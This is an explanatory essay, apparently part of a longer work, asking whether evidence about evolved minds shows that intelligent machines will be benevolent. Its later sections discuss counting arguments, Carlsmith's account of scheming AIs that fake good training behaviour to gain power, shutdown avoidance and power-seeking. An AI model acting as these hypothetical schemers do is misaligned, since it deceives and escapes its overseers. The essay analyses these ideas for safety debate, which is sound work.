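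The human data support a modest version of the claim that intelligence goes with benevolence. In the populations that psychologists and economists have studied, more intelligent people are on average slightly less callous and noticeably more likely to give. But these data, including those on the 1.2 million Swedes, come from one species, so they can't show whether the link holds in others. Researchers could learn more by checking whether the cleverest ravens or chimpanzees in a group are also the ones that feed their companions.

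## Carrying conclusions from evolved minds to minds of another origin

Evidence that cleverness and generosity go together in animals would not show that a clever machine will be kind, because the sample would contain no machines. This would be true even if researchers found that the cleverest ravens and chimpanzees were also the most generous, and then found the same in every other intelligent species.

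People tend to confuse two problems that evidence about minds can have. The first is that there may be too few independent cases, as when forty species provide only as much information as three independent ones would. The second is that the cases may come from outside the *target population*, the population that a conclusion is about. For most people who worry about superintelligence, the target population is machines, but natural selection produced every animal in the evidence so far.

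Studying more evolved minds would fix only the shortage of cases. Suppose a telescope showed us a million planets where intelligence had evolved separately, and the intelligent species was benevolent on 90 percent of them. The cases would be independent, so Galton's objection would not apply. We would know how common benevolence is among evolved species to within a tenth of a percentage point, but we would still not have measured it in any machine.

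Pollsters learned this in 1936, when the American magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to its election poll and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. The magazine had taken many of its names from lists of car owners and telephone subscribers, who were richer than most voters, and Roosevelt's opponents were probably keener to reply. Another two million replies from the same sort of people would have made the magazine more confident without making its prediction more accurate.

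### Reweighting a sample, and the group with nobody in it

Statisticians can often correct a lopsided sample by *reweighting* it, which means counting some cases more than others until the sample matches the target population. In an invented poll of 100 people, 80 own cars, and 40 percent of them support Roosevelt. Of the 20 who don't own cars, 70 percent support him. His raw support is 46 percent. If only half of all voters own cars, each group should count for half, which raises his support to 55 percent and changes the predicted winner.

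In general, each person's weight is

weight = (group's share of the target population) / (group's share of the sample)

Here a car owner gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and a person without a car gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The method assumes that the people without cars who answered are like those who didn't. It also needs some people without cars in the sample. If the pollster had reached only car owners, the weight for everyone else would be 0.5/0, which is undefined, and weighting could not recover their opinions.

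Animals differ in brain size, diet and group life, so we could reweight a large enough sample of them by any of these traits. Their minds all evolved, however, so reweighting can't correct for that. Having evolved may make no difference to benevolence, but we can't learn this from a sample that contains only evolved minds.

Without further assumptions, we can only put limits on the share of benevolent minds in a population that includes minds that did not evolve. Suppose 90 percent of evolved minds are benevolent and a fraction q of the target population evolved. The share of benevolent minds is then at least 0.9q, if none of the others are benevolent, and at most 0.9q + (1 − q), if all of them are. For a population that is half evolved, the range is 45 to 95 percent. For a population of machines, q is zero and the range is 0 to 100 percent, the same as before we observed any evolved minds.

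David Hume raised a similar objection in the *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). One character, Cleanthes, argues that the universe resembles a machine, so a mind something like ours must have designed it. Another, Philo, replies that thought is only one of many causes in one small corner of the universe, and doubts that we can carry a conclusion from a part to the whole. He says that watching a hair grow would not teach us how a human being comes into existence.

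Philo's objection still allows some inferences from a part to the whole. A cook can judge a pot of soup by one spoonful because stirring makes the spoonful likely to resemble the rest. But the minds we can study all evolved, so they are not a well-mixed sample of minds in general, and we need a separate reason to think that other minds resemble them.

### Two explanations of the same animals

People who expect kindness from a machine often feel that the animal evidence must count for *something*. Whether it does depends on the explanations we are choosing between. Consider two:

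- **H1:** Intelligence itself produces benevolence.
- **H2:** Evolved social life produces both. Animals that live in groups need to be clever to keep track of one another, and they do better if they care about their companions.

By Bayes' theorem, a new observation multiplies the odds of H1 against H2 by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation if H1 is true divided by its probability if H2 is true. If both hypotheses give a 90 percent chance that an intelligent social animal will be benevolent, finding a benevolent ape or elephant multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, which is 1, so even a million benevolent species would leave the odds unchanged.

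To tell the hypotheses apart, we need a mind for which their predictions differ, such as an intelligent one with no history of evolved social life. For illustration, we set the probability that such a mind is benevolent at 0.9 under H1 and 0.2 under H2, though nobody has measured either. The last column assumes even prior odds.

| What we observe | Probability on H1 | Probability on H2 | Effect on the odds of H1 | Probability of H1 afterwards |
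|---|---|---|---|---|
| A benevolent, intelligent social animal | 0.9 | 0.9 | None | 50% |
| A benevolent mind without that history | 0.9 | 0.2 | Multiplied by 4.5 | 82% |
| An unbenevolent mind without that history | 0.1 | 0.8 | Divided by 8 | 11% |

Before we observe any mind of another origin, the chance that the first one will be benevolent is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 55 percent. Observing a million kind animals would leave that estimate unchanged, so we would learn more from observing one machine with such a mind.

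We can't observe benevolence directly, only behaviour. Suppose a benevolent machine always behaves helpfully, and an unbenevolent one does so 80 percent of the time, because its makers trained it to or because helping is to its advantage. Helpful behaviour then has a probability of 0.98 on H1 and 0.84 on H2, so seeing it multiplies the odds of H1 by less than 1.2. Unhelpful behaviour has a probability of 0.02 on H1 and 0.16 on H2, so seeing it divides those odds by 8. Helpful behaviour is the weaker evidence because a machine can easily be helpful for reasons other than benevolence. If benevolent machines sometimes do harm by mistake, bad behaviour counts for less. Machines can also be related cases, so ten models that one company trained in much the same way don't count as ten independent observations.

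Octopuses come closest to a natural test because they are clever but have little social life. This counts against the strictest version of H2, which says that social life is the only source of intelligence. If a solitary octopus clearly cared about other octopuses, that would favour H1, but nobody knows what octopuses care about. Octopuses are also products of natural selection, so evidence from them can't rule out a third hypothesis, that some other part of evolved life, such as guarding eggs, produces care.

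Someone might still have good reasons to prefer H1, but those reasons would have to concern how intelligence leads to benevolence. Several writers have tried to give such reasons.

### Learning right from wrong along with everything else

In a 2020 proposal, Peter Railton says that a mind must learn to respond to features of evidence, such as whether a witness is reliable, to understand the world, and to moral features, such as whether somebody is in distress, to act well. He suggests that the two abilities may share a root and depend on each other. If so, a highly intelligent system would be sensitive to moral features as a matter of course, and its makers could not easily remove this sensitivity "without serious impairment" of its other abilities.

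Railton's argument is the right kind for extending conclusions about evolved minds to minds of another origin, because it relies on a mechanism that could work in anything that learns. Dung reads Railton as claiming that systems which become superintelligent will acquire morality by default but not by necessity, so the claim allows exceptions.

Some of the support, however, comes from people. Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, which suggest that when moral learning fails, other learning suffers too. But the link between intelligence and psychopathy is weak, even for callousness alone. Human brains also develop under the influence of genes that evolved in a social species, so H2 would also predict such a link.

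Dung's main reply is the familiar point that a system can understand morality without being motivated by it. "Responsive to moral features" can mean that a system notices distress, or that distress moves it to help. A con artist needs to notice distress, but being moved to help would get in the way. If Railton's mechanism only makes a system notice distress, it gives us no reason to expect benevolence.

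The reply is not decisive. Dung imagines a system that already wants paperclips and asks whether moral knowledge would change its goals. Railton's proposal is about how a system becomes intelligent, and it may acquire some of its goals during that process. Dung leaves open the possibility that learning to notice distress usually involves coming to care about it, in which case a system that wants paperclips and is unmoved by moral knowledge might never develop.

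Engineers could test the proposal without animals by training similar systems with and without material about other people's welfare, then checking whether those trained without it are worse at physics, planning or judging evidence. If they are, the engineers would still need to find out whether the systems trained with it care about welfare or only know about it. If those systems do care, the results would demonstrate that the mechanism in Railton's argument works in machines, which has not yet been shown.

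### Human values in human text

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the fullest recent argument that intelligence and values go together. The argument covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next words in a large amount of human writing. It combines claims about evolved creatures with claims about computation and training, and the two kinds of claim carry over to machines very differently.

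| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Evolved intelligence is full of values, because perception and learning evolved to keep animals alive | Animals |
| Competition for resources gave animals a drive to dominate, and AI has not been through it | Animals, and how people make AI |
| Any intelligence must ignore nearly all the possibilities open to it, so it needs a filter for what is relevant | Computation |
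| Language models get this filter from human text, and absorb human values with it | How people train language models |
| A language model will therefore not pursue a simple goal by monstrous means | The steps above |

Heylighen describes animals as having many *vicarious selectors*, the psychologist Donald Campbell's term for internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Vision likewise picks out dangers and opportunities and ignores most of the background. This convincingly explains why animals can't separate knowing from valuing, but the values are mostly about staying alive, so a mind can have many values and very little benevolence. Heylighen adds that natural selection promotes selfishness at the most basic level.

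The step about computation does apply to machines. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than the number of particles in the observable universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. No computer, however fast, can check them all. Heylighen connects this to the *frame problem*, an old problem in AI of how a machine can tell which of an action's endless consequences are worth considering.

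So every intelligent mind needs a filter, but the filter needn't be moral. Chess programs such as Stockfish face those 10⁸⁸ sequences and play far better than any human, using a filter that picks out moves likely to win. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences of any kind, and in that sense Stockfish has values. A paperclip-maker would similarly need a filter that picks out what matters for making paperclips. Heylighen thinks that a system single-mindedly pursuing one goal would be too inflexible to cope with the real world. That may be true of some designs, but it doesn't follow from the size of the search.

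Heylighen also argues that a machine could never achieve a goal like "eliminate all obstacles", since the possible obstacles, from termites to sunspots, are endless. That is true, but a machine could do great harm without eliminating every obstacle, just as humans have driven many species to extinction without doing so.

The step about text is the most promising, because it describes something language models actually do. Heylighen's example is the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is". A model trained on human writing will very probably continue with "morally wrong" and almost certainly not with "OK". If asked to design a paperclip factory, it won't propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

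But a model that predicts text well has to predict all sorts of text, villains' speeches as well as saints'. Training texts include plans for murder and theft, in crime novels, trial reports and much historical writing, although Heylighen thinks this highly unlikely. Training on text therefore gives a model detailed knowledge of human values and a tendency to write acceptable things in ordinary contexts. Finding out how far this tendency holds in less ordinary contexts, and what further training does to it, requires studying actual systems.

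On Heylighen's account, language models have "acquired preferences" but no goals of their own, because their users supply the goals. Such a model would want neither to harm people nor to see them flourish, so the account, even if right, does not show that language models are benevolent. The model would be helpful in the way a good map is, so Heylighen worries about criminals who use it and about models that flatter unstable people.

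Heylighen argues well from evolution that machines need not crave power merely because humans do. Humans got that craving from a long competition for food, mates and rank, which machines have not been through. The same reasoning applies to kindness, though, because machines haven't been through the history that made humans kind either. If they can pick up kindness from what people have written, they can presumably pick up ambition too, since people have written a great deal about both. A machine might also seek power because power is useful for most other goals. Heylighen's answer to that worry depends on the frame problem, and so on the claim that the filter must contain human values.

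### Contraception and the argument from evolution

Pessimists have their own argument from evolved minds. Natural selection favoured whoever left the most descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. They argue that if such a long and consistent process failed to make creatures that want what it selected for, AI developers should expect the same failure. According to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, this is the primary argument Yudkowsky and Soares make in their 2025 book against relying on gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a network's internal numbers a little at a time to improve its score.

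*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of the book, paraphrases the argument more generally as the claim that we can infer little about what a mind will want in new conditions from how it evolved or was trained. Nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream, or sucralose, a sweetener with practically no food value. On this argument, we therefore cannot predict what today's AI systems will want once they are much more powerful.

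Most people don't have reproduction as their overriding final goal. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* illustrates this with a hypothetical offer to kill you now and use your atoms to build whatever would best spread your genes. A creature that wanted above all to spread its genes would accept, but hardly any human would.

Natural selection shows that a process can select hard for one result and produce minds that want something else. Anyone who thinks that training an AI towards a goal is certain to give it that goal has to explain why training differs from natural selection in this respect.

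As a forecast about machines, the pessimistic argument from contraception has the same two faults as the hopeful argument. It relies on a single case, humans, and natural selection produced them. Other animals would add little evidence because they can't form the idea of genetic fitness. A pessimist who rejects kindness in elephants as evidence about machines can't use human contraception as evidence either, without first showing that natural selection and AI training share the feature that caused the mismatch between what selection favored and what humans want.

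Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that they don't. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly shoot ahead while its good behaviour fails to keep up, much as human abilities shot ahead of anything evolution had prepared for. Pope's explanation of the human case goes like this:

1. A brain learns all the time. At a conservative two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years.
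2. Evolution changes the genes only once in each generation.
3. In most animals, nearly everything that an individual learned is lost when it dies.
4. Humans found a way round this by passing knowledge on through culture. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

The human leap came from removing an enormous bottleneck, and Pope sees no such bottleneck in AI development. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model and adjust it directly, rather than training billions of short-lived learners and throwing away what each has learned.

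Pope treats the mismatch in values in the same way. Modern people learned their values in modern surroundings, not on the ancient savannah. When they use contraception, they are therefore more like a new system that was trained differently than like a system that was trained in one setting and misbehaves in another. Natural selection shaped how the brain learns, and only indirectly what each person comes to want.

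Once we understand why something happened, and know that the cause is absent from a new case, the old case stops being evidence about the new one. Pope illustrates this with a car company whose vehicles sometimes explode. Investigators discover that the company is run by insane clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn from this to avoid landmines, but the explosions are not evidence about cars without them.

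That principle seems right, and it applies equally to optimists. The dispute is over whether the cause is absent. Pope has shown that one explanation of the human leap doesn't fit AI training, but something else about the human case might still apply to AI.

A defender of the pessimistic argument can concede everything Pope says about natural selection and start from the finished human being. Suppose a careful engineer had given our ancestors their taste for sweet things, their sex drive and their love of novelty, and had checked that these drives led to plenty of healthy children in their environment. The people then kept learning, taught one another, and rebuilt their surroundings until they had soft drinks, contraceptives and video games. Their behaviour would astonish the engineer, even though their drives had not changed. The trouble comes from open-ended learning by creatures that can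 remake their circumstances, and it would arise without a billion-to-one ratio between two kinds of learning.

This preserves part of the argument, which still gives a reason to worry about AI systems that keep learning by themselves and can change the world they act in, but much less reason to worry about other systems. Even for the first kind, it is a reason to expect surprises, not necessarily disasters. Developers can also watch a system, test it in many settings and retrain it, which nobody did for early humans. Pope expects ordinary engineering to keep methods for controlling AI behaviour working as AI improves. But he regards systems that repeatedly choose their own training data as riskier, since they could drift away from human values, so the two sides disagree less on this point than their slogans suggest.

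### Did evolution fail at all?

Jacob Cannell questions the premise in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, pointing out that humans outnumber a typical species of great ape by a factor of more than 10,000. If success is measured in copies of genes, natural selection succeeded with humans, whatever their motives for having sex. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually made species lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of dinosaur or elephant civilisations that died out because they had too few children, but we have found none.

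Commenters replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large numbers. Suppose gene A gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but every copy of it slightly reduces the offspring of the whole species. Gene A will spread because its carriers always have more offspring than the rest, even if the species shrinks or dies out. A gene with the reverse effects will vanish, however much it helps the species. By this measure, people who could easily raise six children and choose to have one are not doing what natural selection favours.

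Cannell answers that it doesn't matter which measure we use, because humans do well on any reasonable one. I think the commenters are right about biology, but Cannell has a point about AI. Developers care about results as well as motives, and a machine that wanted something odd yet reliably left humanity thriving would be a kind of success. The human case shows that mismatched motives need not ruin the result, at least so far.

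The human case can't show that the result will usually be good, because it is only one case and it evolved. Cannell also grants that we wouldn't be here to discuss it if our ancestors had stopped having children, so our survival was bound to be part of the evidence. The absence of ruins from earlier intelligent species doesn't have this last problem, but it is weak evidence, because there is no sign that any dinosaur or elephant ever became clever enough to be tested.

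### When a conclusion does carry over

Some conclusions about one kind of thing also hold for another, and knowing why a conclusion holds helps us check whether it carries over. Penicillin works by stopping bacteria from building their cell walls. A doctor who knows this can check whether a new microbe builds that sort of wall. Without knowing it, the doctor couldn't say whether penicillin would cure the new infection, even if it had cured a thousand others. *Mycoplasma* bacteria have no cell wall, so penicillin doesn't harm them.

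To extend a conclusion about a trait to a new kind of mind, someone has to identify what produces the trait in the minds we know and then show that the same cause operates in the new kind. Railton proposes a cause, but nobody has yet shown that it operates in machines. Heylighen describes a process that certainly operates in language models, but it is uncertain whether that process produces benevolence. The contraception argument lacked a mechanism until its defenders named open-ended learning, and the argument now applies to any machine that learns in that way.

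One example of such a check comes from a dispute over whether AI systems will become selfish. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and make them selfish and power-seeking, as it has made many animals. By the standard definition, which the biologist Richard Lewontin gave in 1970, natural selection requires that individuals differ, that the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and that offspring inherit them. AI systems arguably meet all three conditions, since there are many models, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones.

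Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that the conditions hold but reply that they are a bare minimum. Processes can be more or less Darwinian, and AI development is a poor example of a Darwinian process. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent tangle. New systems often come from large redesigns rather than small random changes. Most importantly, people choose which systems to continue, with some idea of what they want.

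Boudry and Friederich consider domestication the closest biological comparison. Breeders also select ruthlessly, but they often select for docility, and cattle have not become more domineering as a result. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* independently suggests breeding as a better model of AI training than natural selection. The comparison is limited because breeders work on animals that already have evolved drives, and because they can only select for behaviour they can see.

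Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that natural selection would fully act on AI systems if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. Heylighen gives the same warning, with the example of self-copying programs that start to compete with people for electricity. What biologists have learned about selfishness and altruism would then apply to machines. Altruism evolves mainly among relatives and among partners who can return a favour, and Hendrycks doubts that machines far more capable than humans would meet those conditions in their dealings with us.

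## From most possible minds to most likely minds

People who distrust animals as a guide to machines often start from the whole range of possible minds instead. Their reasoning usually goes like this:

1. A superintelligence could have any of a vast number of final goals.
2. Only a tiny share of those goals include caring about people.
3. **We know of nothing that would steer the machine towards that share, so every possible goal is about equally likely.**
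4. The machine therefore almost certainly won't care about people.

This is a *counting argument*. Step 1 is close to the orthogonality thesis, and Yudkowsky's two to the trillionth power possible minds help make it plausible. Step 3 turns "most possible goals" into "the most probable goals", and most of the dispute is about this step.

Arbital's *Random utility function* gives a decent defence of step 2. It argues that a superintelligence with a randomly chosen goal would very probably be the moral equivalent of a paperclip-maker. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them, and the article defines a random one as a computer program picked at random, with complex programs less likely than simple ones. But the article distinguishes this from picking at random among the agents that actually exist, so its argument supports step 2 but not step 3.

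In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the whole argument to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare among possible proteins to have arisen by chance. The creationist calculation leaves out natural selection, which keeps small improvements, so a whole protein never had to arise at once. Gyges believes MIRI's case rests on the same mistake. That goes too far, because MIRI has other reasons, but it is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on step 3 alone.

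### Random chords and random goals

The usual defence of step 3 is the *principle of indifference*: if we have no reason to favour any of several possibilities, we should give them equal probabilities. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) describes the simplest way to misuse it. A book we haven't seen is either red or not red, so we give red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, and the three probabilities add up to more than 1. An optimist makes the same mistake by saying that the chances are even because a superintelligence will either care about us or not.

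Dividing up the possibilities more carefully doesn't always help. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked about a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on a circle. How likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? Here are three ways to work it out:

- Pick both ends of the chord at random, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is **1/3**.
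- Pick a radius and a random point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at right angles. The triangle's sides lie half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if the point is on the inner half. The probability is **1/2**.
- Pick a random point inside the circle, and draw the chord that has this point as its middle. It is longer than a side if the point lies within half a radius of the centre. That inner circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is **1/4**.

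Each method spreads probability evenly over something different, whether ends, distances or midpoints, and none of them is the one right way to be random. The question has a single answer only once someone says how they will pick the chord. "A random goal" is incomplete in the same way. We could spread the probability evenly over goals that fit into an English sentence, over computer programs of a certain length, or over the possible settings of a neural network. Caring about people could get a different share of the probability each time.

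### Small shares and strong selection

Pessimists have a good reply. Bertrand's three answers disagree, but they all lie between 1/4 and 1/2, whereas nearly every natural way of describing the possible goals gives caring about people a tiny share. Some of the possible settings of an enormous neural network would produce a superintelligence, and presumably very few of those would be friendly. To make friendly ones common, we would have to write a lot of specific information about human welfare into our description of the possibilities, which looks like cheating.

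The reply is probably right about the shares, but a tiny share of the possibilities can still be the usual result. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as clever as a mouse, presumably only a tiny fraction would give it legs, and most would produce something like a blob of brain tissue. Yet nearly every clever animal on land has legs, because natural selection favoured animals that could move around. The specific information does have to come from somewhere, but the process that makes the minds can supply it.

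The example doesn't show that AI training favours concern for people as strongly as life on land favours legs. Nobody knows how hard it would be to set up a process that did. It only shows that the answer depends on two quantities:

odds of benevolence = (number of benevolent goals / number of other goals) × (average chance of the process picking a given benevolent goal / average chance of it picking a given other goal)

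Counting gives the first ratio, and step 3 assumes the second is 1. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ other goals for every benevolent one. If the process favours each benevolent goal by a factor of 2⁹⁰, the odds are 1,024 to 1 against benevolence, but if the factor is 2¹¹⁰, they are 1,024 to 1 in favour.

### Machines that would fake good behaviour

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applied counting to a narrower question about *schemers*, which are AIs that perform well in training as a way to gain power later. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. An AI that wants gold coins will do well, and so will one that wants the reward itself. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible over all of time might do equally well, if it realises that collecting coins will get it through training with its goal intact. So might an AI that wants staples, or happiness. Far more goals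 therefore lead to good performance through scheming than without it.

This argument is better than the general one because it already allows for some selection, by including only systems that do well in training. Its conclusion is that most of the goals among those systems are still schemers' goals.

Even so, Carlsmith doesn't conclude that training will probably produce a schemer, because training may favour one type of system over another regardless of how many goals each type could have. Similarly, if Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is some evidence about where he had dinner, but he may prefer Mexican food. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy counting argument", despite calling it "unprincipled and informal": there seem to be lots of ways for a system to end up as a schemer, so without a good account of why training would avoid them all, we should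 take the possibility seriously.

Overall, Carlsmith estimates a chance of about 25 percent that a system will scheme if it pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, is somewhat more capable than a human, and was trained with the standard methods of 2023. Carlsmith says this estimate is based on intuition.

*Scheming AIs* also explains how quickly selection could overcome a large difference in numbers. Suppose goals that lead to scheming outnumber other goals by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and each step of training can at least halve the possibilities. A hundred steps would make up the difference, and a very large training run may well have more than a million. But this only helps if something in training works against schemers, which by definition perform well in it. Carlsmith suggests that scheming itself may reduce performance, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning to work out that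 pretending is worthwhile and to keep checking whether it is time to stop.

### By the same reasoning, no network could learn to add

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope parodied Carlsmith's argument in their AI Optimists essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A neural network *overfits* if it memorises its training examples but fails on new ones. A network must compute a fairly specific function to get new examples right, but one that overfits can answer them in any way at all. There are therefore far more ways to overfit than to learn the real pattern, so by the parody's reasoning we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

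Belrose and Pope work this out for networks that learn to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. If a network trains on 992 of the problems, about 10^430,096,561 functions would match all its training examples. A function picked at random from these would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any new problem right. But networks trained on those 992 examples do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

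Some networks fit their training examples but fail on new ones, and their internal settings can be quite close to those of good networks. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks by deliberately rewarding failure on new examples. The networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on the rest. Ordinary training still produced good networks instead, with 98.5 percent accuracy on new examples.

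Belrose and Pope conclude that we should give up the principle of indifference altogether. They say it works for dice because people design dice to behave that way. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

Several commenters on the essay replied that the parody counts functions when it should count the internal settings that training adjusts. Many different settings can compute the same function. As a toy example, suppose a network's settings are a string of 100 bits. A rule that takes 20 bits to specify leaves 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ strings produce it, while only 2¹⁰ strings produce a rule that takes 90 bits. A random string is then 2⁷⁰ times as likely to give the simpler rule. "Add the two numbers" takes far fewer bits to specify than a list of 100 million arbitrary answers, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks will learn to add.

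It's much less clear what this improved count predicts about scheming. A schemer can have almost any goal, so it can have a very simple one, which should make schemers more likely. But schemers also have to do extra reasoning, and Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage of a simple goal. To decide, we would need to know how real networks learn, and once we knew that, we would have little need for the count.

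Carlsmith replied to the essay that indifference can still give us a starting probability, which evidence then changes. If we know only that one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer, we would put the chance that it is Mortimer, one of the residents, at about one in a thousand, even though the murderer wasn't picked at random. Likewise, it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had seen how large networks behave, even though the worry turned out to be wrong.

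Suppose the city where Bob ate dinner has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The chance that he ate Chinese food is 91 percent if we treat every restaurant as equally likely, and 33 percent if we treat every cuisine as equally likely. These answers are far apart, as Bertrand would have expected, but both make Chinese food a serious possibility. Now suppose we learn something about Bob that is 100 times as likely if he ate Mexican food as if he ate Chinese. If we count by restaurant, the odds shift from 10 to 1 for Chinese over Mexican to 10 to 1 against, so modest evidence about Bob matters more than a complete list of restaurants.

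Belrose and Pope are right that a naive count fails badly for neural networks. But removing one reason to expect scheming doesn't lower its probability to 0.1 percent. That figure requires evidence that training works against schemers, and they offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. If that tendency still matters in very capable systems, it is better evidence than any count of goals.

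### Why power is useful for most goals

Pessimists also make a claim about the means of achieving most goals. Bostrom's idea of *instrumental convergence* is that some things, such as staying alive or acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that counts sand would both benefit from more electricity. If Bostrom is right, we could predict something about a machine's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

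Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, investigates how much of this one can prove. Tarsney's agent gives every possible outcome a score and always takes the option with the highest expected score. To represent our ignorance of its goals, Tarsney draws the scores at random, under three conditions:

- Swapping scores between outcomes never makes a set of scores more or less likely, so no outcome gets special treatment. Tarsney calls such a distribution *symmetric*.
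- The draw rules out no range of scores in advance.
- The agent almost certainly doesn't give every outcome the same score, since it would then have no goal.

This avoids much of Bertrand's problem, because Tarsney's results hold for every distribution that meets the conditions, not just one even spread. Some of the problem remains, because someone still has to decide what counts as one outcome. If we split an outcome into ten versions, each version gets the same treatment as every other outcome.

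An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes. Tarsney proves that if one option lets an agent do everything another option does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first option extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will almost surely choose it. Survival is an example, because a surviving agent can do nothing, just like a destroyed one, but can also do other things.

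Tarsney concedes that real choices seldom look like this, because most of them open up some possibilities and close off others. We can relabel the outcomes to compare more options, but Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and an agent that scores good ones 1 and bad ones 0 has two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leaves the others at 1/12 each.

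| Agent | Expected score if it rules out one outcome | Expected score if it boosts one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are good | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent wants the first sort of power, and the other agent wants the second. We can't infer from symmetry which kind of agent we are likely to meet, so we can't predict its choice.

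The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Both agents would want that, unless they already expected to do very well without it or the downsides of trying were too great. Tarsney's results are therefore more informative about a machine with a good chance of taking over the world than about one that has to coexist with many rivals. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

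### What would help an agent and what it will do

Power can be useful to an agent that never tries to seize it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together claims that need separate arguments:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of final goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
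- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and disastrously lose its power.

Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Most people pursue some money, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

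A pessimist can correctly answer that a paperclip-maker has no such scruples, but it doesn't follow from instrumental convergence that real machines will lack them. If the pessimist's only reason for thinking they will is that most possible goals leave people out, the pessimist is relying on step 3 again.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the pessimists. It considers the objection that an AI may have no use for *extreme* power. This is plausible for a limited goal, like having fun tonight, but the paper argues that extreme power would serve many open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, better than moderate power would. It says the argument that a misaligned AI would try to take over is credible but not established.

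Thorstad also examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that compares how many goals favour each of two actions. The goals are all the ways of reassigning an agent's rewards among the situations it could be in. If one action keeps more options open than the other, at least as many of these goals favour it as favour the other. A machine that is switched off has only one situation left, so most of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

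Thorstad replies with an example called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states where the machine counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem shows that most shuffles favour going there. Yet any sensible agent would see that a thousand ways of counting sheep are not much different from being off. The count has changed because we described the machine's options differently, which is Bertrand's problem again.

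Thorstad also objects that we can learn little from shuffling about the values an agent is likely to have. Suppose you value helping an old woman across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Only 6 of the 24 ways to shuffle these values among the four acts put helping her first. A longer list of crimes would make that share smaller, but it wouldn't make you more likely to commit one. People don't get their values by shuffling, and a machine that learns its values from reasonably good training wouldn't either. Turner has since come to regard the theorem as an irrelevant counting argument.

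### How much a count is worth

Counting possible goals does give us a reason not to assume that a machine will be benevolent. Few of them include our welfare, so a process that did nothing to favour those few would be very unlikely to produce one. Anyone who expects benevolence should be able to point to something in the process that favours it.

This reason gets weaker as we learn more about the process. A lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, so a stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it with a random guess. If the stranger knows that the combination is a year beginning with 19, the chance is 1 in 100, and the owner, who knows the combination, can open it every time. AI developers are somewhere between the stranger and the owner, since they can reward the behaviour they want but can't directly check which final goal produced it.

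## What is known about the AI systems people build

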